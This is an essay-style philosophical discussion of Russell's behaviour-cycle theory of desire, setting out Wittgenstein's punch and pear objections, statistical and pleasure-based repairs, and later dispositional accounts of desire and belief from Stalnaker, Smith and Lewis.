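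The woman who hopes that a stranger will recover can do nothing about it, so there may be no behaviour-cycle. Russell knew of such cases. Griffin reports that Russell's 1918 prison notes list "impractical wishes", which prompt no action towards what the person wishes for, as an apparent difficulty for behaviourism. In 1921 Russell still wrote that people want the universe to bring ultimate happiness, although no movements tend to cause it.

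## Wittgenstein's objection to Russell

Almost anything can end a desire, including things nobody would want. Wittgenstein's best-known example against theories like Russell's comes from *Philosophical Remarks*, which he drew from his manuscripts of 1929 and 1930. A man wants to eat an apple, but somebody punches him in the stomach and he loses his appetite. If a desire is for whatever ends it, then the man wanted to be punched.

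Baumann points out that Wittgenstein had started to criticise theories of this kind in his notebooks of 1914–16, before Russell held one.

### The punch

The example amounts to a short argument:

1. A desire is for whatever ends it.
2. A man wanted an apple, and a punch in the stomach ended his desire.
3. So the man wanted the punch.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the story about the punch could easily be true. Since the man did not want the punch, a desire is not always for whatever ends it.

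Russell might complain that describing the man as wanting an apple begs the question, because it assumes that we can say what a desire is for without knowing what ends it. But even if we say only that the man was restless, walked towards the fruit bowl and lost interest when somebody hit him, the theory still seems to imply that he wanted to be hit, which is no easier to believe. Russell did make an exception for cycles of behaviour that an accident interrupts, but to use it he needs a way of counting the punch as an accident.

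Griffin observes that Wittgenstein doesn't say whose theory the punch is meant to refute, but Griffin has little doubt that it is Russell's. Kenny, in *Wittgenstein*, quotes a passage from the same discussion in which Wittgenstein names Russell. Wittgenstein writes that only two things are involved when a thought is true, the thought and the fact. On his account, Russell adds a third, an event that counts as recognising the fact as the right one, perhaps a feeling of joy. Wittgenstein compares Russell's view to saying that if I give someone an order and am pleased by what he does, he has carried out the order.

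Wittgenstein returns to orders in *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, after his death. In his example, someone who has been told to fetch a yellow flower explains his choice by saying that this one gave him a feeling of satisfaction after he heard the order. But he was not told to fetch whichever flower would give him that feeling.

According to Engelmann's *Wittgenstein’s Critique of Russell’s New Theory of Judgment in Philosophical Remarks*, Wittgenstein also thought that Russell's new theory led to an infinite regress. A regress might start because, if a feeling of joy has to show that the apple was what the man wanted, something has to show that he was joyful about the apple and not about the weather. A second feeling would raise the same question.

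### The apple and the pear

The *Blue Book* also gives a milder case, in which a man wishes for an apple and is content with a pear. Wittgenstein says that, as Russell uses the word "wish", it makes no sense for the man to say "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me". People do sometimes say this, so they must be using the word differently.

Wittgenstein accepts that we could adopt Russell's usage and call a certain tension "the expectation that B will come" if B's coming relieves it. It would then be true that we don't know what we expect until it happens. But people don't normally talk this way about what they expect or wish for, and Russell was offering a theory of desire rather than proposing a new use of the word.

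Names of this sort also differ from the ordinary expressions in that learning one doesn't help us understand another. Kenny supposes that he feels delighted excitement when he expects Lucy and unbearable nausea when he expects George. Anyone who understands "the expectation that Lucy will come", and knows who George is, also understands "the expectation that George will come". If the first phrase were just the name of the excitement, someone who had learned it wouldn't know what the second meant. Griffin applies the point to desire. A theory has to treat "an apple" and "a banana" as different ways of filling the gap in "wanting *x*", and it can't do this if each complete phrase names a different discomfort.

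The pear example is harder for Russell to answer than the punch example. Baumann finds two objections in Wittgenstein's remarks. One is that Russell confuses the cessation of a desire with its satisfaction. The punch ends the man's desire but doesn't please him. Baumann thinks Russell could repair this part of the theory by requiring satisfaction and not just cessation, so that the punch would no longer count as what the man wanted.

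The pear, however, passes the repaired test, because the man went to look for something to eat, found a pear and was content as a result. So even the repaired theory implies that he had not wished for an apple in particular. That is wrong if he did wish for an apple, however much he enjoyed the pear, though it may be right if he was merely hungry.

### What a wish settles in advance

The other objection is that a desire already settles what would fulfil it. "A wish seems already to know what will or would satisfy it", Wittgenstein writes in section 437 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, even when that thing doesn't exist yet. He finds this puzzling, and asks where this "determining of what is not yet there" could come from. In his Cambridge lectures, which Baumann quotes, he argued that future experience can't determine what I wish for now, because my wish may never come true. Nothing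 that happened later could change the fact that the diner who gave up on carbonara had wanted carbonara while he was still looking for it.

In section 440, Wittgenstein denies that "I should like an apple" means that I believe an apple will quell a feeling of nonsatisfaction. The difference shows up when we compare two claims that Annie might make about herself:

- An apple would put an end to this craving.
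- An apple would fulfil my wish for an apple.

Annie can test her claim about her craving by eating an apple, and it may turn out to be false. There is nothing to test in her claim about her wish, because she will have had the apple she wished for even if the craving continues. The next section of the *Investigations* draws the same distinction. An event that stops my wishing doesn't necessarily fulfil my wish, and perhaps I would not have been satisfied if I had got what I wished for.

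Philosophers call the link between a wish and its fulfilment an internal relation, one that holds because of what the related things are, so we don't need experience to discover it. In the *Tractatus* (1921), Wittgenstein gives the example of two shades of blue, one brighter than the other. We can't conceive of those shades not standing in that relation. By contrast, hunger has an external relation to the food that relieves it. In a passage Kenny quotes, Wittgenstein says we can only guess which food would satisfy a hunger, whereas to describe an expectation by what is expected is to describe it internally.

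Wittgenstein thinks the word "unsatisfied" makes it easy to confuse fulfilling a wish with ending a feeling. In section 439 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he asks in what sense a wish is unsatisfied, and whether we are thinking of a feeling such as hunger. If we are, it is natural to suppose that a wish, like hunger, is for whatever takes the feeling away.

### Whether people's mistakes answer the objection

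Russell's best answer is that people are often wrong about what they want. In his examples, a man who punishes criminals thinks he wants to reform them, and a jilted lover goes round the world believing he wants to travel. If a wish already determines what would fulfil it, we might expect the person who has it to know what that is.

Some of Wittgenstein's remarks are open to this answer. In section 441 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he says that, in the ordinary practice of expressing wishes, the question whether I know what I wish for before I get it "cannot arise at all". He adds that anyone who has learned to talk knows what he longs for. Kenny reports that in *Philosophical Remarks* Wittgenstein even appealed to self-knowledge to support the internal relation, on the ground that nobody has an image in mind and wonders whether it is an expectation or a memory. Russell's jilted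 lover is a good reply to anyone who concludes from such remarks that people always know what they want.

But Wittgenstein's objection doesn't require that people always know what they want. In section 441 he also allows that people say "I don't know myself what I wish for", and Baumann notes that an account of content in terms of fulfilment does not seem to imply any particular view of how people know their own desires. Suppose Russell is right that the jilted lover wants the woman to suffer but thinks he wants to travel. The lover is mistaken about which desire he has, but a desire that she suffer is still fulfilled only if she suffers, whether or not he knows he has it. So the example counts against infallible self-knowledge, but not against the internal relation between a desire and its fulfilment.

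To support his theory, Russell would have to show that when people are wrong about what they want, they are wrong about what will end their discomfort. People do make such mistakes. Annie might expect a ham sandwich to settle her, eat it and feel as restless as before. She could say that she got what she wanted and it did her no good, or that it turned out not to be what she wanted. These seem to be different discoveries. On Russell's theory they are the same, because in both cases she wrongly predicted what would bring her to rest.

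It isn't always clear which discovery someone has made, and people with a vague longing may have no better way to find out what they want than to try things. Russell's theory fits these people well, but not someone who has asked for an apple and is only waiting for it to arrive.

### The coal-cellar

Russell had himself used a very similar argument in his 1913 *Theory of Knowledge*, against the American philosopher and psychologist William James, who was a neutral monist, as Russell later became. James held that a man's idea of his dog counts as knowledge of the real dog if it can lead him, through one experience after another, to the sight and feel of "a jumping, barking, hairy body".

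Russell imagines that he wishes to be with his dog and sets off for the next street, hoping to find him there. On the way he falls into a coal-cellar, where the dog has also fallen. His idea of the dog has led him to the dog, but he can't be said to have known where the dog was. As Griffin explains the objection, James needs to distinguish intended consequences from unintended ones. That would require a theory of desire, and Russell implied that James would find it hard to provide one using only causes and effects. Eight years later, Russell published a theory of desire based almost entirely on causes and effects.

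The 1913 example is about knowledge. Russell wishes to be with his dog and falls into a coal-cellar where the dog is, so his wish comes true by luck. Griffin makes the example an objection to Russell's later theory by removing the dog from the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so the theory seems to imply that Russell really wanted to fall into a coal-cellar.

It is unclear why Russell didn't notice this. He might have forgotten an argument he had used on a different subject, but Griffin rejects this explanation because Russell's prison notes of 1918 discuss knowledge and desire together. Griffin's best guess is that Russell thought the exception for accidents and other interruptions protected him.

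Psychoanalysis had helped persuade Russell of his theory, but it doesn't help defend the theory against this objection. A psychoanalyst might say that the fall was no accident. By Russell's definition, he would then have had an unconscious desire to fall into a coal-cellar, since that is what ended the search. Griffin thinks an analyst would be far more likely to say that the fall served some other purpose, such as getting Russell out of a stressful appointment later that day. But the fall might make him miss several appointments, and the way the search ended doesn't show which of them he wanted to avoid. To identify it, the analyst has to ask what Russell was trying to achieve, a notion Russell had hoped to do without.

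### What an internal relation explains

Saying that a wish and its fulfilment are internally related doesn't explain how a wish can be about something that hasn't happened. In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein argued that a proposition represents a possible fact by being a picture of it and sharing its structure, as a musical score shares a structure with the sounds on a gramophone record. By the time of *Philosophical Remarks*, he was applying the idea of a picture to wishes and expectations, but Kenny quotes his admission that however we construct a picture, someone can always mean it in different ways. A picture of a man eating an apple could illustrate a wish, a memory or a warning.

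Another difficulty is that a wish that never comes true has no event to be related to. According to Crane, in *Wittgenstein on intentionality and mental representation*, this is a useful way to understand what puzzled Wittgenstein about intentionality, the mind's capacity to be directed at things. People can represent things that never exist, yet we are inclined to think that a thought must be related to whatever it represents.

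In the 1930s Wittgenstein came to think that there was no such relation to explain, and that the apparent link between a wish and the world was a rule of grammar. By "grammar" he meant anything a person must grasp to use a word properly, such as the fact that one plays patience alone. The relevant rule is that "the wish that *p*" and "the wish that the event *p* satisfies" are two ways of specifying the same wish. Section 442 of the *Investigations* describes someone who sees a man pointing a gun and says that he expects a bang. When the bang comes, we may feel that it must somehow have been in the expectation already. Wittgenstein answers that we use the same words to express the expectation and to describe what fulfils it. "It is in language that an expectation and its fulfilment make contact", he writes in section 445. P. M. S. Hacker, one of his leading interpreters, thinks that this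 resolves the puzzles of intentionality.

Crane argues, against Wittgenstein, that there is more to the link between an expectation and its fulfilment than grammar. Suppose someone expects the postman to bring the mail on Tuesday. Unknown to her, the local parson, Mr Smith, also works as a postman, and on Tuesday he brings the mail. His delivery fulfils her expectation, though she never expected the parson. Somebody else could know exactly what she expected, and understand the word "expectation", without knowing that Mr Smith's arrival would fulfil it, because they lack knowledge of the world. Wittgenstein had made an exception for "indefinite" expectations, such as those that list alternatives, but Crane thinks that this one is perfectly definite.

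A defender of Wittgenstein can accept the story. The parson's delivery fulfils the expectation because he is a postman, and anyone who learns that he is one learns something about him. Before anyone learned this, it was already settled that the expectation required the postman to bring the mail. The story doesn't support Russell either, because the parson's delivery would fulfil the expectation even if the woman took him for a visitor and went on waiting for the postman.

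Crane's doubt about grammar has a better basis than the parson. The rule applies to a wish we have already described as the wish that *p*, and it doesn't explain what makes that description correct. Similarly, we know without running an experiment that a portrait of Churchill is a good likeness only if it looks like Churchill, but this doesn't explain what made it a portrait of Churchill and not of his brother. Crane would say that a wish represents what would fulfil it, but he admits that "representation" is arguably just another word for what we wanted to explain.

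Wittgenstein did suggest where an answer might lie for people who can talk. In section 441 he says that nature and training dispose us to express our wishes spontaneously in certain circumstances. Elsewhere he says that an expectation arises from a situation, as when someone expects an explosion because an explosion is to be expected. But these remarks don't amount to a theory, and they don't obviously cover a hungry owl. In *Philosophical Remarks* he was willing to exclude such cases. Kenny quotes him as saying that salivation is not expectation, however exactly one measures it, a remark that seems aimed at Pavlov's experiments on dogs.

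Baumann thinks that Russell's neglect of the internal relation is beyond repair, but concedes that Wittgenstein offers no alternative account. Baumann seems to be right about Russell, who took the ending of a desire to determine what the desire had been for. But other causal theories may survive the objection. The portrait is of Churchill partly because he sat for it, which is a causal fact, but it is still a good likeness only if it looks like him. Similarly, some causal fact about the man at the fruit bowl, such as how he was disposed to act before anyone hit him, might make his wish a wish for an apple, and it would still be a matter of grammar that only an apple fulfils it.

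## Attempts to save the theory by statistics, interruptions and pleasure

Russell could reply to Wittgenstein that the man at the fruit bowl wanted whatever behaviour like his tends to bring about, regardless of what stopped him on this occasion. Such behaviour usually leads to an apple, not a punch in the stomach, so on this view he wanted an apple. The wording of Russell's definition seems to allow this reply, since it describes a behaviour-cycle as movements "tending to cause a certain result".

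### What such behaviour tends to bring about

Griffin calls this the statistical version of the theory. It requires a small change to Russell's definition of a cycle's purpose, from the result that does end the cycle to the result that tends to end it. Russell also mentioned the "appropriateness" of an animal's actions for a certain result, but Griffin doubts that this word can help him. We usually call behaviour appropriate when it is a sensible or acceptable way of getting something, so we must already know what the animal is after. If "appropriate" means only "natural for that kind of creature", the theory would still depend on probability alone, because Russell rejected anything like Aristotle's essences and would have to explain what is natural by how likely such creatures are to behave in that way.

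A defender of Russell also has to ask how searches like this one usually end, rather than what reliably ends them. A punch usually ends a search for an apple, even though such searches seldom end in a punch. If a desire were for anything that reliably stops it, the man would have wanted the punch.

To answer that, we need to know which searches are like this one. We work out a probability from a group of cases, called the reference class, and a single event belongs to many such classes. A man's chance of finding an apple looks different if we compare him with people in orchards, in winter or in a famine. There is no generally accepted way to choose among these classes, and Griffin grants that it might seem unfair to demand one from Russell.

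But Russell's difficulty is worse than the usual one. Ordinarily we know what it is to look for an apple, and have to decide only which searches for apples to count. On the statistical version, we can't start there:

1. To classify a man's behaviour as apple-seeking, we need to know that behaviour of that kind tends to end in apples.
2. To know what behaviour of that kind tends to end in, we need a collection of examples.
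3. To collect the examples, we need to know which behaviour is apple-seeking.

We need the probability to pick out the class, and the class to work out the probability.

One way to avoid the circularity is to sort behaviour by bodily movements and count, say, every walk towards a fruit bowl, but this gives us the wrong classes. People walk to fruit bowls to tidy them or to put down their keys, and they look for apples by climbing trees or going to the shops. The philosopher David Pears thought Russell's theory best fits hunger, sex and similar needs. Griffin replies that even these have no distinctive movements in human beings. People brush their teeth and talk about postmodernism in the hope of sex, but they also do both for other reasons.

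Sorting by movements works better for a routine such as a dog's turning in circles before it lies down. The turning flattens the grass outdoors but tends to damage the carpet indoors, and Griffin wouldn't say that his dog turns in order to damage the carpet.

### Incompetent agents and impossible aims

Even if we had the right class, the statistical version would misdescribe people who are bad at what they do. Suppose the police in a town chase 100 suspects in a year, catch 20, and the other 80 escape. The statistical version then implies that the police want suspects to escape, and that the 20 arrests were failures. Griffin, who uses an ineffective police force as his example, concedes that some forces do let well-connected criminals go. But it would be cynical to conclude this about every ineffective force.

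A defender might look for a narrower class. Suppose that 15 of the chases took place inside shops with guards at the doors, and that the police did well there:

| Chases counted | Number | Arrests | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chases | 100 | 20 (20%) | 80 (80%) |
| Chases inside shops | 15 | 12 (80%) | 3 (20%) |
| Chases elsewhere | 85 | 8 (9%) | 77 (91%) |

An officer running after a shoplifter is taking part in a chase inside a shop, which is also one of the 100 chases. The theory implies that she wants to catch him if we count only the chases in shops, but that she wants him to get away if we count all 100. Any class of cases in which people tend to succeed belongs to a wider class in which they don't. Griffin notes that we could select a class of successes, but that failures are easier to find.

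A better reply would be to read "tends to cause" as "makes more likely". If the police never chased suspects, there would presumably be no arrests, so chasing suspects raises the chance of an arrest from zero to one in five and lowers the chance of an escape. This gives the right answer about what the police want. But chasing suspects also raises the chance that a patrol car will crash, and the police don't want that either.

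The reply doesn't help with people who want something impossible. Many inventors have tried to build a perpetual motion machine. None has succeeded, and their efforts haven't made success any more likely. However we choose the class, it will contain no successes. The attempts do tend to produce scrap metal and disappointed inventors, but nobody would say that the inventors wanted either. Griffin makes the same point about the search for the elixir of life.

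Baumann would like to travel to Paris from far away, within ten minutes and at little cost. Unlike the inventors, he does nothing about his desire, because he knows he can't fulfil it, so there is no behaviour whose usual ending we could look up. He might smile and say yes if somebody made him a credible offer. But appealing to what he would do identifies the desire partly with a disposition, and Baumann thinks this turns Russell's theory into a different one.

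### Accidents

Russell's other defence is his exception for interruptions by death, accident or a new cycle. In his example, a boy you have hired frightens off a bird that is on its way to eat your peas. The bird didn't want to meet the boy. Russell could likewise say that the punch was an accident, so it doesn't show what the man wanted.

Russell saw that interruptions pose a difficulty, but thought it minor. He writes that if interruptions are frequent and animals seldom complete their cycles, the characteristics of a cycle may become "almost unrecognizable". But even a single interruption is a problem, because we can't learn a cycle's purpose from its ending unless we already know whether the cycle was complete.

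Death is the easiest interruption to recognise, because we can usually tell that an animal has died without knowing what it wanted. Death is followed by permanent rest, so without the exception for interruptions, as Griffin points out, we might conclude that every living thing constantly desires to die.

Accidents are harder, because Russell defines an accident as the intervention of purely physical laws causing mechanical movements, and physical laws apply to everything we do. Griffin imagines holding a bottle of beer that slips from his fingers and smashes on the floor. This was an accident if he wanted a drink and a success if he wanted to drop the bottle, but the bottle falls in the same way in both cases. Russell's remark that a falling animal's centre of gravity moves as it would if the animal were dead doesn't help, because the same is true of a bungee jumper, who jumped on purpose.

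In his summary, Russell adds that the special properties of nervous tissue must help to cause the movements in a cycle. This condition excludes the fall of a stone, but not every accident. Baumann borrows a case from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, in which Abe and Kay are climbing and Abe wants to kill Kay. The thought makes Abe so nervous that he loses his grip on the rope, and Kay falls to his death. Abe's desire caused his hand to open, by way of his nervous system, and this brought about what he desired, but he didn't let go on purpose. Some philosophers call the causation in such cases deviant, but Baumann thinks that none of them has convincingly explained what makes it so.

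In everyday life, we recognise an accident by first working out what somebody was trying to do. The punch was an accident because the man was trying to get an apple. If he had been trying to provoke a fight to get out of a dull lunch, the punch might have been what he wanted.

### One cycle giving way to another

Anthony Kenny argues in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963) that the exception for new cycles makes Russell's definition "wholly unusable". Griffin illustrates the problem with a person who goes to the fruit bowl, picks up an apple and eats it. She may have wanted an apple all along, or she may have gone to get a banana, found that there were none left, and decided to have an apple instead. In the second case, we would naturally say that one cycle interrupted another. But her movements until she reached the bowl are the same in both cases, so we have to know that she wanted a banana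 to know that there was an interruption.

Statistics don't save the theory either. Most people who go to get a banana probably eat one, but people often replace a difficult aim with an easier one. In Griffin's example, a man repeatedly sets out to do 75 push-ups but settles for 50 because of pain and exhaustion. Going by how his efforts usually end, we would wrongly conclude that he only ever wanted to do 50.

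According to Griffin, Kenny also thinks that the exception leads to an infinite regress. To identify one cycle, we would first have to identify the cycle that interrupted it. But something might have interrupted that one too, so we would have to identify a further cycle, and so on. Griffin finds this too strong. To know that somebody has stopped looking for a banana, we need to know only that she has started doing something else, not what she is doing it for.

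It is still hard to say when a cycle has started. Rest is also an unreliable sign of whether a cycle was completed or interrupted, although Russell says that a completed cycle normally ends in rest. Animals rest in the middle of a long hunt, and busy people finish one thing and go straight on to the next. Griffin describes a couple who have dinner, flirt, go home, have sex, smoke a cigarette and fall asleep. If falling asleep is the rest that ends the cycle, the theory seems to imply that the purpose of the whole evening was the cigarette.

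Wittgenstein complained that, as Russell uses the word "wish", we don't know what we wish for until the wish has ended. Griffin thinks the situation is somewhat worse, because we may not know even then.

Baumann considers the reply that a circle of this kind needn't be vicious, since we explain many ordinary concepts in terms of one another. But "behaviour-cycle" is largely a technical term, which Russell introduced to explain what it is to desire something. If we can't tell where a cycle ends without knowing what the animal desires, the term doesn't explain anything.

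### Marking the boundaries by feeling

The dissertation *A Study of Russell's Theory of Desire* rejects the charge of circularity. It emphasises that Russell gave introspection an important role in identifying feelings and sensations, so he is not confined to what an onlooker can see. Feelings seem to be his best hope of distinguishing completed cycles from interrupted ones. He holds that a discomfort starts each cycle, so we could say that a cycle is complete when its discomfort stops, and interrupted if the discomfort continues while a stronger one takes over.

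Griffin tests this idea on a hungry animal that notices a predator stalking it while it looks for food. The animal probably doesn't feel hungry while it runs for its life, though the hunger will return once it is safe. Russell treats hunger as a sensation, and it is hard to see how a sensation could continue without being felt, so the animal's discomfort has stopped. The proposed test therefore implies that its search for food was complete when the predator appeared, which is no better than saying that the man wanted the punch.

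The test also requires very specific discomforts. The woman at the fruit bowl would need one kind of discomfort for lack of a banana and another for lack of an apple, and she would have to feel the difference. Griffin reports Kenny's point that the feelings themselves would have to make clear what they were for, and finds this incredible. The requirement also fits badly with Russell's view, learned from psychoanalysis, that people often misjudge what would relieve their discomfort.

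### Requiring that the ending please

Baumann repairs the theory by counting only endings that satisfy the agent, which excludes the punch. He thinks Russell's own requirement that a cycle end in pleasure may already exclude it. It might, since a man who has just been winded will clutch his stomach, and Russell counts an experience as uncomfortable if it sets off movements to end it. But Russell also counts an experience as pleasant if it merely causes no movement, so the repair needs pleasure in the ordinary sense.

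Baumann also requires that the pleasure come from something the discomfort led the agent to do. This excludes the man with the drugged coffee if he was drinking it anyway. But suppose he was restless because he wanted an apple, and made the coffee to take his mind off it. Then his discomfort led him to drink the coffee, and drinking it made him happy. To exclude this case, we would have to add that his behaviour must lead to his happiness in the right way, and the example of Abe's slip on the rope showed how hard it is to specify that way.

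Requiring pleasure improves on statistics in one respect. The police presumably enjoy making arrests and don't enjoy watching suspects disappear, so they count as wanting arrests even if only 20 in 100 attempts succeed. But the requirement still can't count the inventors as wanting a perpetual motion machine, because no attempt has ever ended in the pleasure of having built one.

The repaired theory also gives the wrong answer when people settle for something else. The man who stops after 50 push-ups is relieved because of something he did, and the woman enjoys her apple, so the theory counts their desires as fulfilled. For the same reason, it counts Wittgenstein's pear as fulfilling a wish for an apple. Requiring greater pleasure would not help, since a man who wished for an apple may find that he likes the pear better. Conversely, an inventor might get what he wanted and be bored by it,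 and the theory would then imply that he hadn't wanted it.

Pleasure also can't be used to distinguish desires that the same event fulfils. In Baumann's example, one person wants candidate A to win an election and another wants candidate B to lose it. If A wins, both may be equally delighted, and their delight doesn't show which of them wanted what. Yet the desires are different, because a third candidate's win would have fulfilled only the second person's desire.

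Baumann allows one way to make finer distinctions. Someone who ducks into a bank may be escaping a storm or a talkative neighbour, and the bank ends both troubles. We can tell the two cases apart by what sent the person inside, so a theory like Russell's should include the causes that start the behaviour as well as the result that stops it. This is harder with theatregoers. One person may go to a play for its staging and another for its literary quality, and both may be going because they saw the same poster.

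### Problems for Russell and problems for others

Some of these difficulties come from choices that another causal theorist needn't make. Russell defined accidents by mechanical movement and pleasure by its effects on movement, and both definitions are easy to drop. He also wanted to explain desire by what animals actually do. Griffin thinks it would have been anathema to Russell to appeal to what somebody would have done had there been bananas in the bowl. A theorist who accepts such appeals can distinguish the woman who wanted a banana from one who wanted an apple, and say something about the desire to be in Paris in ten minutes.

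Others might limit the theory to simple cases. *A Study of Russell's Theory of Desire* defends it as adequate for animals and simple human desires, though it would need considerable elaboration for complicated conscious ones. Baumann thinks we could read it as an account of basic drives, but that this wasn't Russell's aim and makes the theory much less interesting. Difficulties remain even for simple desires, such as the hunger of the animal that fled from the predator. Griffin says the behaviourists came closest to a usable behaviour-cycle with the single experimental trial, such as one run of a rat through a maze. But the experimenter decides where the run begins and ends.

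Other difficulties don't depend on Russell's definitions. Griffin considers a version of the theory that Russell would have rejected, on which an image of something absent starts the behaviour and the presence of that thing ends it. A man pictures a policeman, then hides in the shadows, puts on a disguise and drives through red lights until an actual policeman stops him. The ending matches the image, but he didn't want to be arrested. Anyone who defines the object of a desire as what ends it has to distinguish getting what one wanted from being stopped or settling for a substitute, and these can look and feel alike. And if nobody can achieve an aim, there are no successful endings from which to learn what it was.

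## Desire as a disposition to act, and its dependence on belief

Before anyone hit Wittgenstein's man in the stomach, he was disposed to go to the kitchen if he thought the apples were there, or to the shop if he thought only the shop had any. A disposition is a tendency that something can have without showing it, as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Later defenders of the motivational account explain the content of a desire by such dispositions, not by what happens when the desire ends.

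### What people would bring about if their beliefs were true

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined desire and belief together in his book *Inquiry* (1984), in a passage quoted by Stanley in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. To desire that *p*, on Stalnaker's definition, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about *p* if one's beliefs were true. Suppose a man walks to a fruit bowl because he thinks it contains apples, but the apples are made of wax. His walk doesn't get him an apple, but it would have if his belief had been true, so on this definition he wanted one.

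Smith (1987) defended a similar view in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. Followers of Hume hold that people need a desire as well as a belief to be moved to act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation of this kind of theory, to desire *p* is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring *p* about. A cruder theory that leaves out belief implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Smith's kind of theory avoids this implication, because believing that telephoning strangers makes her stutter doesn't dispose her to telephone them.

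Pineda-Oliva thinks that Stalnaker's definition should cover perceptions and memories as well as beliefs, because people also rely on what they see and remember. Only those about where to find a thing or how to get it need to be accurate, so the man at the fruit bowl may be wrong about the capital of Australia. With these changes, the definition also fits a dog that can smell where its food is, even if dogs have no beliefs.

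Neither the punch nor the pear is a problem if desire is a disposition to act. The punch removed the man's dispositions to get an apple, but he had never been disposed to get himself punched. If he had believed that somebody was waiting by the bowl to hit him, he would presumably have stayed away. As for the pear, if he would have chosen an apple when he thought he could have either fruit, he wanted an apple, even if the pear left him contented.

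It also doesn't matter if people usually fail. The police who catch only 20 suspects in 100 run to where they think the suspect is, and would catch more if they were right more often. The inventors of perpetual motion machines would have succeeded if their beliefs about physics had been true. It is less clear what to say about someone who tries to square the circle with ruler and compasses, since his beliefs about geometry could not be true in any possible situation.

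Dispositions can also distinguish desires that the same event fulfils. Russell's theory couldn't separate a voter who wants candidate A to win from one who wants candidate B to lose. If both came to believe that only a third candidate could beat B, only the voter who wants B to lose would be disposed to help that candidate.

Smith's wording handles side effects better than Stalnaker's. A man who walks to the shop for an apple knows that he will also wear down his shoes, so he is acting in a way that will bring this about if his beliefs are true. But he isn't disposed to do whatever he thinks will wear down his shoes, such as rubbing them against the kerb.

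### Belief and desire define each other

What a desire disposes a person to do depends on what they believe. Suppose an onlooker sees Fred walk over to a heater. Fred may want to get warm and believe that it gives out heat, or he may want to cool down and believe that it is an air conditioner. Either would explain his walk, so the onlooker needs to know what Fred believes to work out what he wants.

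Stalnaker's account of belief doesn't specify what someone believes independently of what they desire. For him, believing that *p* consists in a disposition to do what would tend to fulfil one's desires if *p* and one's other beliefs were true. (Like many authors, he writes "satisfy" for "fulfil".) So Fred believes that the heater gives out heat if he is disposed to act in ways that would tend to fulfil his desires in that case. To apply this account, we must already know what Fred desires, which is what we were trying to find out.

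This circle need not be vicious, because we can define two things together. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, describes how the philosopher David Lewis allowed people to introduce names in pairs. We might introduce "Jack" and "Jill" as names for a brother and sister who run the village shop, then identify them by finding two people who fit the whole description. But if we say only that Jack and Jill are each other's twin, we may find the right pair and still not know which of them is Jack.

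Lewis defined belief and desire together in much this way. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, introduces the theory with a man called Karl. We may know every physical fact about Karl, including his surroundings and history, but not what he thinks or what his words mean. We have to work out his beliefs and desires from these facts. On Lewis's view, they are whatever states play the roles that everyday psychology gives to beliefs and desires. These states must lead Karl to act more or less sensibly and must respond more or less sensibly to the evidence of his senses.

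A joint definition of belief and desire that leaves out the senses and uses only the link with action gives us very little information. It implies that some of Karl's states combine to cause behaviour, and that the behaviour would make the content of one state true if the contents of the others were true. This relates the contents to one another but doesn't determine what they are, so it doesn't determine when Karl's beliefs are true or his desires fulfilled.

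### Two boxes

Suppose Karl has to choose between two closed boxes, each of which holds either an apple or a pear. He thinks the probability that the left box holds an apple is 0.9, and the probability that the right box does is 0.1. An apple is worth 1 to him and a pear is worth 0.

We score a box by multiplying the value of each fruit by the probability of finding it there, then adding the results. The left box scores (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9, and the right box scores (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0) = 0.1, so Karl takes the left box.

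Now exchange apples and pears throughout, in what he believes as well as in what he values:

| | Karl wants an apple | Karl wants a pear |
|---|---|---|
| Left box: probability of an apple | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Left box: probability of a pear | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right box: probability of an apple | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right box: probability of a pear | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of an apple | 1 | 0 |
| Value of a pear | 0 | 1 |
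| Score of the left box | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score of the right box | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The scores are the same, so Karl takes the left box on both interpretations. We couldn't tell the two interpretations apart by offering him more boxes, because whatever probabilities we choose, the exchange only changes the order in which we add the same numbers. The ambiguity remains even without probabilities. Taking the left box would get Karl an apple if it held an apple, and a pear if it held a pear, so both interpretations meet Stalnaker's two definitions. Researchers who try to infer a machine's goal from its choices face the same ambiguity.

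Asking Karl won't settle the matter if we also have to work out what his words mean. If he says "apple", someone who thinks he wants a pear could suggest that "apple" is his word for pears.

Lewis thought that we use contents to keep track of mental states much as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures. But choosing between the two interpretations isn't like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because people who use different scales don't thereby disagree about how hot the soup is. If Karl opens the left box and finds an apple, he has got what he wanted on one interpretation but not on the other.

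### How perception could break the tie

The exchange works only if we can change Karl's beliefs as freely as his desires. Suppose he gives a probability of 0.9 to the left box containing an apple because he watched an assistant fill ten boxes like it, in good light, and saw her put apples in nine of them. If we interpret him as wanting a pear, we have to say he mistook each of those apples for a pear. That interpretation would fit his choice but not how he formed his belief.

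Stalnaker adds a condition of this kind. He thinks that beliefs indicate facts, much as a tree's rings indicate its age. We believe that *p* if we are in a state that, under optimal conditions, we would be in only if *p* were true, and because it was true. Stanley quotes Stalnaker's conclusion that beliefs have determinate content "because of their presumed causal connections with the world". If apples cause Karl's belief about the left box, the belief is about apples. We can then use the definition of desire to infer that he wants an apple, since he would get one by taking the box if the belief were true.

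Lewis also needed to add something to his theory. Stalnaker explains in his 2004 paper that if we interpret a theory only by asking what would make it true, almost any world will contain something that does. One of Lewis's remedies was to prefer interpretations that use natural rather than artificial categories. This might rule out the suggestion that Karl wants something that is an apple before noon and a pear afterwards, but it doesn't help us choose between apples and pears, which are equally natural. *Stalnaker on Lewis on Intentionality* points out that Lewis also used causal constraints. On Lewis's view, the cause of a perception mainly determines what the perception contributes to the content of a belief.

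Anyone who appeals to everyday psychology has to be careful about which cases they count as typical. *Of Mice and Madmen* argues that if "typical" means statistically common, a theory like Lewis's lets us interpret anyone as having any desires at all. Russell's defenders had a similar problem when they tried to work out what a man wanted from how searches like his usually end.

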